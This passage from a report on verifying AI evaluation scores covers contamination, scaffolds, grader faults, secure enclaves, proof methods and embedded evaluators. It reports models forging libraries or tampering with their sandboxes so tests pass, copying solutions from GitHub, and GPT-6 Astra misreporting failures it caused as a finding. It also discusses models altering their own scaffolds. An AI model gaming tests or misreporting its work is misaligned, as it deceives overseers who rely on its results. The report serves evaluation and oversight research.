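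New tasks can also help check an old score. Suppose the model passes 124 of the original 200 tasks but only 96 of 200 new ones. If the two sets were equally hard, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap would suggest that the model had trained on the old tasks or on material close to them. The company could reply that the new tasks are harder, and an auditor would have to read both sets to judge whether they are.

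This order doesn't prevent distributional contamination, and the model may already know the code in which a new bug occurs.

### Checking the training data

An auditor could instead try to verify what the company trained the model on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes a setup in which the developer provides a record of the training, including the data and saved copies of the weights, and the auditor tests whether the record is true. Repeating the entire training would settle this but would be enormously expensive. Without further rules, a developer could easily fake a record, for example by claiming that training started from the finished weights.

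*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. The software records each training step, with a short fingerprint of the weights before and after it and a hash of the data. It then repeats a random selection of steps, about 1% in Liu and Sharma's tests, to check that the recorded data produced the change in the weights. An auditor can use the record to find out whether the training included a particular piece of text. They tested the method on models with 100 million to two billion weights. For the largest, it made training at most 19% slower.

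The method wouldn't work for the invented company without changes. The auditor needs the model's starting weights and access to the finished model, which the company wants to keep secret. The fast version also depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers, and assumes the developer can't alter or imitate it.

The record identifies data by its hash, so it also wouldn't show that the company had trained on a reworded task. Training on reworded tasks can still invalidate a test. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 13 billion weights reached GPT-4's level after training on rephrased test questions.

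## Can they rule out a weak scaffold or a poor test?

Suppose the hypothetical company tests the model it sells in a single registered run on 200 new tasks drawn at random, and proves that the model passed 124. Readers then know that the model scored 62% with the company's scaffold and grader. They still don't know how it would score with a better scaffold, or whether the test measures skill at AI research.

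### Why a proved score is only a minimum

Let P(S) be the number of tasks that the committed weights pass with scaffold S, including its prompts, tools and limits. The company has proved that P(S₀) = 124 for its own scaffold S₀. Luck aside, it follows that

```
the highest P(S) over all scaffolds S  ≥  P(S₀)  =  124
```

To show that a model is below its 60% danger threshold, the company would need P(S) < 120 for every scaffold that its engineers, its customers or a thief with a copy of the weights might realistically use. Although one run can show that the model is able to pass 124 tasks, no number of runs can show that it is unable to pass 120, because somebody could always write another scaffold. A proved score of 55% might come from a model that can't do the work, or from a capable one that had ten minutes per task and no debugger.

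Proofs therefore work better for claims that a model is highly capable than for claims that it is still safe. Developers have reasons to make both. Truong and colleagues note that topping a leaderboard can bring attention and investment, while a poor grade on a safety benchmark can bring a penalty. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* leads with results such as 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems. In the safety report on the same model, OpenAI had to compare Astra's score on internal debugging with a threshold for stronger safeguards, so a lower score was more convenient. Tests of a model's ability to do AI research create the sharpest conflict, because a high score can impress investors but also oblige the company to slow down.

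### How much a scaffold can change the score

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 642 tasks in which an agent must change real open-source software. They ran three models with downloadable weights in three scaffolds and allowed 50 minutes per task. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and do not have this time limit on commands.

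| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest difference, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

The scaffold hardly mattered for two of the models, but it mattered a good deal for Inkling, especially on the 51 hardest tasks, where Inkling passed 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode. On the invented company's test, a difference of 7.5 points would be 15 tasks, enough to lower a score from 62% to 54.5%.

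These results probably understate what a bad scaffold can do. All three scaffolds were built to help the model, and most of the tasks were easy for these models, which left little room for improvement. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent, so the scaffolds' scores might also have differed under a tight token limit. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compares seven scaffolds on one software task, also found that the choice of scaffold affected running costs more than the tool interface did.

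The size of the token budget can even change which scaffold looks best. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) compares ways of running agents on long research and optimisation problems. On four tasks from the FrontierSWE benchmark, the paper's new method trailed the strongest alternative on every task after a quarter of the budget, but led on all of them at the full budget, by about five points on average. A developer that compared the two in good faith on a small budget would have chosen the method that does worse at the full budget for its official test.

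*BeyondSWE* (2026) doesn't show that a low token limit is harmless, because agents use more tokens when they are stuck. Success on its software tasks rose with token use at first, then levelled off or fell, and in many long runs agents kept searching and attempting repairs that failed. Dan and colleagues found that the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one. To test whether a low limit matters, a tester has to run the same tasks at several limits, and the upper limits may need to be generous. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), which uses 48 tasks from machine learning research projects, allows 100 million tokens per run.

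Published scores often differ in both the model and the scaffold used. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* discusses a test made of freelance projects. An agent passes a project only if human judges find its work at least as good as a paid professional's. When the test came out, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5, running in a stronger scaffold, later reached 15.8%. Even with proofs of both scores, readers would not know how much of the gain came from the new model.

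### Making a low score more convincing

A developer can't prove that no better scaffold exists, but it can rule out particular explanations for a low score. Dan and colleagues report that 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 642 runs hit the 50-minute limit, and that 65 of those passed anyway. Even if the other 13 had passed with more time, the model's score would have risen only from 94.9% to 96.9%. The invented company could publish the same figures for its own runs. Those figures wouldn't show whether the model planned its work differently because of the time limit, or gave up early because the scaffold's instructions were confusing.

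The company could also prove scores at several budgets and show where they stop rising. Better still, it could invite outsiders to write scaffolds and agree in advance to prove the result of each one. If 20 skilled teams tried and none got the model above 52%, a reader would have good reason, but not proof, to think the model couldn't reach 60%.

Someone also has to check the setup for mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Human researchers can make the same mistake. A proof of each run would still have been valid, and would have made the false conclusion look better supported.

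### One task from the first prompt to the grade

Even the claim that a model passed a task under the stated conditions is hard to prove in full when the model works as an agent. Suppose that in one of the company's tasks, the model has to find and repair a faulty code change that raised a training run's error rate. A proof of inference covers only the model's replies. For the ordinary programs that run during the task, the company would need a proof of program execution, such as one from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or weaker evidence.

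| Step | Example | What a proof of inference covers | What the rest needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | The model reads the logs and asks to search the code | The model's reply to that prompt | A rerun, or a proof of execution, to show that the scaffold built the prompt correctly |
| Shell command | The computer runs the search and returns the matching lines | Nothing | A proof of execution, or a signed log |
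| Training job | The model edits a line and trains a small model for two hours to see whether the error falls | Nothing | A signed log and trust, or an auditor who repeats the job |
| Test suite | The grader runs the company's tests on the repaired code | Nothing | A proof of execution, or an auditor's rerun |
| Grade | A program checks that every test passed, or a second model judges the diagnosis | The second model's verdict, if the company committed to its weights | A proof of execution for a program, or a signed verdict from a human grader |

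The shell command is the easiest place to cheat. Its output becomes part of the next prompt, and a proof of inference doesn't verify where that prompt came from. The company could add the name of the faulty change to the search results, just as it could invent a web page. To get a low score, it could replace the results with "permission denied", which would make the task harder for the model. Every proof of inference would be valid in both cases.

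A proof of execution could close this gap for a simple search through a committed copy of the code. Closing it is much harder when a command depends on the clock, the network or other programs running at the same time, because the proof has to use recordings of these as inputs, and someone has to vouch for their accuracy.

The training job is even harder to prove. Judging by Xia and colleagues' figures, proving a step of light fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as running it. At that rate, proving the two-hour job would take about 83 days. The company would more likely have the computer sign a log of the results. A signature shows that nobody altered the log afterwards without the key, but a company that controls the computer and the key can sign a false log. An auditor could repeat the job and check that the error falls again, even if the numbers differ slightly.

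### Passing the tests without doing the work

A proof of execution also depends on the state of the computer when the program starts. The original grading software for SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests in the same sandbox, or isolated environment, that the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could replace the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED" and get full marks without editing any source file.

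Gemini, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling sometimes used related tricks when they couldn't download a software library, forging one or tampering with the stored copies. Their solutions passed the tests in their own sandboxes but failed when Dan and colleagues applied the code changes to a clean copy of the system. A zero-knowledge virtual machine could have produced a valid proof of these false passes, because the tests did pass in the altered environment.

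The company's statement should therefore require the grader to start from a committed clean copy, apply only the changes the agent submitted, and then run the tests. This procedure still misses a fake library inside the submitted changes, which Dan and colleagues look for separately.

Copying is harder to exclude. While the network was open, one leading model copied published solutions word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them. The company can commit to a rule that its agents have no internet access, but a proof about recorded inputs doesn't rule out an unrecorded connection. Outsiders have to rely on network logs, an inspection or the company's word.

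### Faults in the grader

Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that follows the instructions passes and every other solution fails. Applying that standard to SWE-Bench Pro, they repaired or removed 480 of its 731 public tasks.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired or removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or environment | 247 | Correct solutions fail |
| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 141 | Correct solutions fail |
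| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Correct solutions fail |
| Tests miss part of the work | 34 | Incomplete solutions pass |
| Instructions give away part of the answer | 22 | The task is too easy |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

The total of 480 overstates how many tasks gave wrong results, because for 223 of them the only specific repair was to the grading files, often just to stop irrelevant tests from running. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken and warns that such flaws can misrepresent safety cases, a developer's arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

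Most of the faults made correct solutions fail. In one task, the instructions told agents to use an application's folder name, so some reported "Sample.app", while the test expected "Sample". No system that Dan and colleagues tried on the original task solved it, but once the instructions mentioned the missing step, all five systems they tested did. Faults like this matter most when a developer says its model is below a danger threshold, because they lower the score without anyone intending it. Other faults let incorrect solutions pass. The tests for a new storage function checked only its error handling, so a function that always returned "false" would pass.

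The zero-knowledge statement contains the grader exactly as the company wrote it, so a proof that this grader passed 124 answers is valid even if 20 of them are useless. The company could add a proof that, on every task, the grader accepts the engineer's original fix and rejects unchanged code. Dan and colleagues confirmed both for all 642 tasks in the new version. This check would catch a grader that accepts everything or can't run at all, but would probably miss both of the faults just described.

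To find those, twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspect tasks. Whenever the review led to a repair, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the repaired task from the revised instructions alone. The invented company could do the same for its 200 tasks and let an auditor inspect a sample.

### Tasks unlike real research

A test with a perfect grader may still measure the wrong thing. The company's tasks all have answers that an engineer has already found, but researchers also have to choose which questions to study, design experiments and decide what the results mean. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson et al., 2025) reviews about 100 studies of benchmarks and lists this kind of mismatch between a test and the ability it is supposed to measure among the field's systemic flaws.

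Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap using tasks its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round. Six models each attempted 11 tasks once, without human help and with roughly the information a new employee would get. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to planning research. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding than on designing informative experiments and interpreting results, which suggests that a set of debugging tasks would overstate a model's research ability.

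*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) compared two models that roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one figure. Measured against the standard Epoch sets for its employees, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. None of the six models in that round met the standard in full on any task. Someone choosing between the two leaders by the index would not have seen the 17-point gap, even with a proof of every benchmark score behind it.

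A combined index hides differences between skills, which may be part of the explanation. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that an earlier Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Chance may also have contributed, if the November round was as small as October's. In October, the two companies' leading models both scored 65%.

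Epoch's 65% means that the work met 65% of the items on a checklist. Hong and colleagues say that the work on every October task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it, so a model could score 65% without completing any task. The invented company's 62% counts whole tasks passed, so the two figures aren't comparable. Neither figure is the share of a researcher's job that a model can do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect higher scores on three tests of paid digital work to go with greater usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do a whole job.

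### Giving critics a fixed target

Outsiders can judge a test only if they know how it works. When Epoch reviewed eight other benchmarks in October, it verified one, found three flawed and couldn't judge the remaining four because too little information was public. Public tasks can at least attract useful criticism. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026 after finding serious faults. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, leak checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

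Commitments to the scaffold, the grader and the model's answers make such a trail harder to rewrite. For example, an auditor might later open the scaffold and find that it stopped every command after 30 seconds, which would have killed the two-hour training job. The company couldn't then claim that the real test used a different version.

A fault in the grader is fairly easy to correct. Suppose the company's next model passes 114 tasks, or 57%, and the company announces that the model is below the 60% threshold. The auditor then shows that the committed grader rejected eight correct answers. Regrading the same answers gives 122 passes, or 61%, and any dispute is limited to those eight answers, which nobody can now change. A fault in the scaffold requires a new run, because the old answers don't show what the model would have done with more time or better tools.

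The company could also publish the scaffold's code from the start, since it needn't contain any of the tasks. Outsiders could then try it with a downloadable model on similar public problems. If that model scored 40% with the company's scaffold and 60% with an ordinary one, outsiders would have a strong reason to ask for a rerun. The company's own model might gain more or less from the change. Inkling's and GLM-5.3's scores changed by very different amounts across the same three scaffolds.

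## What do secure hardware and outside evaluators offer instead?

The hypothetical company could run its whole test inside a secure enclave, including the shell commands and training jobs that a proof of inference leaves out. The test might run at close to normal speed, and the chip would sign the result. Readers would have to trust the chip's maker, and they still couldn't tell whether the company chose sensible tasks or a good scaffold. Somebody would have to see the company's records and talk to its staff to judge that.

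### How a test runs in an enclave

Whoever owns a computer can normally read everything in its memory, and can promise to run one program but run another. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how an enclave makes both much harder. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

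Suppose an auditor has its own secret tasks and wants to run them on the company's secret model. The two could proceed as follows:

1. They start an enclave on a rented machine. Each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it, from the firmware up to the test program. These hashes are the enclave's measurements.
2. The enclave generates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt data for the enclave, but only the private key can decrypt the data, and it never leaves the protected memory.
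3. The auditor and the company each send the enclave a random number. In reply, each gets an attestation, signed by the chip, that contains the measurements, the public key and that number.
4. Each of them checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of software it has approved. The random number shows that the attestation is new.
5. If everything matches, the company encrypts its weights and the auditor encrypts its tasks. Each then uses the enclave's public key to send it the key to their data.
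6. The program runs the test and sends out only the result that both sides agreed to release.

From the measurements alone, the auditor would know that the machine runs some fixed program, but not what that program does. Trask and colleagues therefore want every layer to have public source code that always compiles to the same file. The auditor, or anyone it trusts, can then compile the code and check whether the file's hash matches the measurement.

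The company may also want to hide parts of the code that runs its model, and the auditor can't approve code it hasn't seen. Trask and colleagues suggest letting the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. The listed functions would do things like add two arrays of numbers, and none could send data out of the enclave.

Both sides still have to trust the chip manufacturer, because the lowest layers of software are secret and the manufacturer vouches for the signing keys. They also have to assume that the manufacturer and the machine's owner aren't colluding. Any flaw in the approved software could leak data or produce a false result.

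The invented company could also use an enclave to test its model on its own 200 tasks. A public program would check the weights and tasks against the commitments c_W and c_D, run the scaffold and grader, and output only "124 of 200", so nobody outside the company would need to see the tasks. The program could also run the shell commands and the two-hour training job itself, so the company couldn't plant the answer in a search result. But if the model needs the internet, the enclave has to let data in and out, and answers could come in or tasks could leak out over the same connection.

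An enclave doesn't stop the company from publishing only its best run, and whoever starts the enclave can turn it off. So the company would still need a public register of runs.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype and measures its cost. The protocol has three stages. In the optional first stage, the enclave makes a smaller version of the model by rounding its weights, and signs a statement that the smaller model came from the original. Next, the enclave runs the audit and publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the model, audit code and data to the score. Finally, an enclave that serves customers checks that it has the audited weights. With each reply, it returns an attestation linking the model, prompt, reply and score.

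The last stage would let the invented company link its test result to its product without a zero-knowledge proof. The rounding stage provides weaker evidence. If the company tests the small version but serves the full one, customers know the two are related, but not that both versions would get the same score.

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves on four processor cores, without a GPU. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion weights, which Schnabl and colleagues rounded to 4 bits each to save memory. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: the multiple-choice test MMLU, a summarisation test, and ToxicChat, which checks for toxic replies.

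| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by about 10% but more than doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. It cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU, mostly because it ran without one. At these rates, the invented company's 200 million tokens would cost $11,600 and take 3.4 years on one machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to be as little as five times with a suitable GPU.

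They also suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so readers can choose which attestation to trust. A false score would then require every system to fail. But the weights and tasks would be less safe, because a flaw in any one system could expose them.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

Google announced a larger trial in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how outside evaluators tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights, while Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts. Google's partners were the nonprofit OpenMined, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Singapore's AI Safety Institute, and MLCommons, which produces the AILuminate safety benchmark.

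A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested only GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of data. The new trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, and ran on a Google Cloud machine with Intel's memory encryption and one 80 GB Nvidia H100. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the exchange.

The prompts came from an AILuminate reserve that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff grade them. In a separate test, Singapore's institute used private prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

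The paper gives no scores, so readers learn nothing about how safe the model is. It puts the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article and wasn't measured in the trial. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code.

They also admit three weaknesses. The model relied on proprietary code that they couldn't replace in the time available, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code or restrict it to approved functions. Outsiders can't reproduce individual builds of the operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

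These weaknesses matter because the prompts were supposed to be hidden from Google, which owned the model and the machine, built the operating system and vouched for what the machine was running. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the ideal design requires. The trial still protected the prompts better than Google's ordinary service, which would have received them as plain text.

Model size is another limit. At one byte per weight, an 80 GB GPU holds fewer than 80 billion weights, so a model with 400 billion weights needs more than five such GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that protected GPUs couldn't yet work together. Trask and colleagues describe clusters of protected GPUs as their next step.

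Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could stop a model that altered its own scaffold or sandbox, because the hash would no longer match. Catching a change made partway through a long agent task would require further checks during the task, because the enclave measures software as it loads. Trask and colleagues warn elsewhere that an administrator who could log in might change the code after users had received the signed hash.

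### Attacks on enclaves

Schnabl and colleagues cite several kinds of published attacks on enclaves. Some reveal secrets through side effects of a computation, such as its timing. Others interfere with the enclave while it runs, or make two memory addresses refer to the same place. Some attacks require physical access to the machine, and the invented company would have that access if it ran the test in its own building.

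If the company extracted a chip's signing secrets, it could sign an attestation for a score of 200 out of 200 without running the test. A machine in a data centre that neither the company nor the auditor controls would therefore give better evidence. Attestations also include the chip's firmware version, which lets auditors reject versions with known flaws but doesn't protect against flaws that only the attacker knows about.

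### Rerunning the model with TOPLOC

A verifier who already has the weights can check a reply by running the model again, without an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof. An exact comparison of the two runs' internal values would often fail because different GPUs round differently. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a fingerprint that tolerates small differences. For every 32 new tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding affects these least, and encodes them in 258 bytes.

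The verifier runs the prompt and the finished reply through the model together and compares the largest values with the fingerprints. This can be up to 100 times as fast as writing the reply token by token. If the invented company's model wrote 20 million of the 200 million tokens, the fingerprints would take up about 160 MB, compared with 3.7 TB for FlashProve's proofs.

Ong and colleagues tested the method with 2,000 prompts and replies of 2,048 tokens. It detected every case where the provider had used a different model, and never rejected an honest provider. In other tests, it detected changes in numerical precision and hidden instructions, including one to praise tacos. It also worked when the provider and the verifier used different GPUs.

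But the fingerprints show only that the model processed the reply, which the provider could have produced some other way. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could generate the reply with a cheap model, then run the expensive one on it once to make valid fingerprints. The invented company could do the same with a diagnosis written by an engineer. A verifier might notice if the model was very unlikely to have generated those words, but the method doesn't include this check.

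TOPLOC was designed for models with public weights. For a secret model, the company would have to give the verifier a copy or let the verifier work inside the company. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a compromise. Devices on the network would monitor the company's traffic. The company and the verifier would rerun declared computations on hardware that each had supplied, then compare the results under controlled, confidential conditions. This could give an auditor evidence about which computations took place and whether the company did them correctly.

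### Checking one path through the model

The sampled proofs of March 2026 let a verifier check a model's output without having the weights or rerunning the model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the verifier picks one number in the output and recalculates it from the numbers that feed into it. It then picks one of those numbers at random and repeats the process until it reaches the model's input. Checking a whole path matters because two similar models often differ noticeably only in their later layers, so a single check in an early layer would probably miss that one had been swapped for the other.

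For Llama-2-7B, the provider takes milliseconds to commit to a run, while zkLLM takes minutes to prove the entire computation. The verifier checks a path in about 12 milliseconds. The proof is about 3.4 MB, including the weights along the path.

The sampled method offers a weaker guarantee. It should catch a provider that ran a noticeably different model. In one experiment, it distinguished the chat version of Llama-2-7B from the base version. In another, the researchers tried to forge internal values that would pass the check, and failed on all of the roughly 3.5 million paths.

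A cheating provider is harder to catch if it changes as little as possible. If it alters one number in a layer of 4,096, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it. The verifier would need about 12,300 paths to catch the change 95% of the time. The researchers leave protection against every kind of cheating in language models as an open problem. Like other sampling methods, theirs suits checks on cost-cutting providers better than it suits the invented company's test. Each proof also reveals some of the weights.

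### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator working inside the hypothetical company could investigate things that proofs and enclaves cannot reveal. The evaluator could look for bugs missing from the pool of tasks, request a rerun with a better scaffold, and ask the engineers whether they used a stronger model that the company had never tested.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case for assessing risk. Outside evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. By then, the company may have used it internally for a long time. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to problems, which a test of the model alone can't show.

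In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants evaluators to study information it can't make public, and to publish their evidence and conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the METR team can use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto publication. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

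METR had much less freedom in an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal August report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR has also published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. Scores on internal engineering tasks are only indirect evidence on that question.

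OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as partners. The assessments mainly cover whether models behave as intended and whether the company's safeguards work. None of the four partners has announced a check of OpenAI's tests of AI research ability, such as the one based on 41 real bugs.

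Transluce's work comes closest to an audit of private benchmarks, because it will review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms:

- The team has six weeks from early December, with access to a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts of earlier runs.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
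- OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but doesn't pay Transluce.
- OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public report. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The last term would be a serious obstacle in the invented company's case. If its engineers used an unreleased Model B that scored 80%, an evaluator under the same agreement could find and test the model but couldn't tell the public the result.

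Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

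Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise.

Even full access may not make an evaluator independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The rules for accountants would probably bar people with such ties from an audit. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms with METR,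 and those terms address publication more than staffing or the power to end the arrangement.

The size of the team would matter less for a test of 200 tasks than for a judgement about a whole company. If each task took two hours to review, six people could review them all in less than two weeks, but they could hardly check every token in the transcripts by hand.

Commitments, proofs and attestations can help an evaluator inside the company, because staff could otherwise show the evaluator a tidier set of tasks than the one they used. If the company published its commitments beforehand, the evaluator can check the files against them, and a later evaluator can confirm that it has the same files. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

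| Method | Whom or what readers must trust | Cost | What stays secret | Use for agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the checking program | About 40 to 95 times the computing of an ordinary run in the newest systems | Weights and tasks, if the system hides both | Cover the model's replies, but nobody has shown them on very long texts |
| Enclaves | The chip makers, the machine's owner and the approved software | Less than 5% extra on a GPU, by Nvidia's figure; 48 times the cost per token in a prototype without one | Weights and tasks, unless someone breaks the enclave | Can cover commands, training jobs and grading, but large models need several protected GPUs |
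| TOPLOC | A verifier who has the weights | One quick rerun, up to 100 times as fast as writing the reply | Nothing from the verifier | Shows that the model read a reply, but not that it wrote it |
| Lightweight sampled proofs | The assumption that a cheat would run a noticeably different model | Milliseconds of computing and about 3.4 MB per proof | Most of the weights, but each proof reveals some | Poor, because a few changed numbers can escape the check |
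| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators' skill and independence, and the company's openness with them | Weeks or months of skilled work | Whatever the agreement keeps out of the public report | Can question the tasks, scaffold and grader, but can't check every step |
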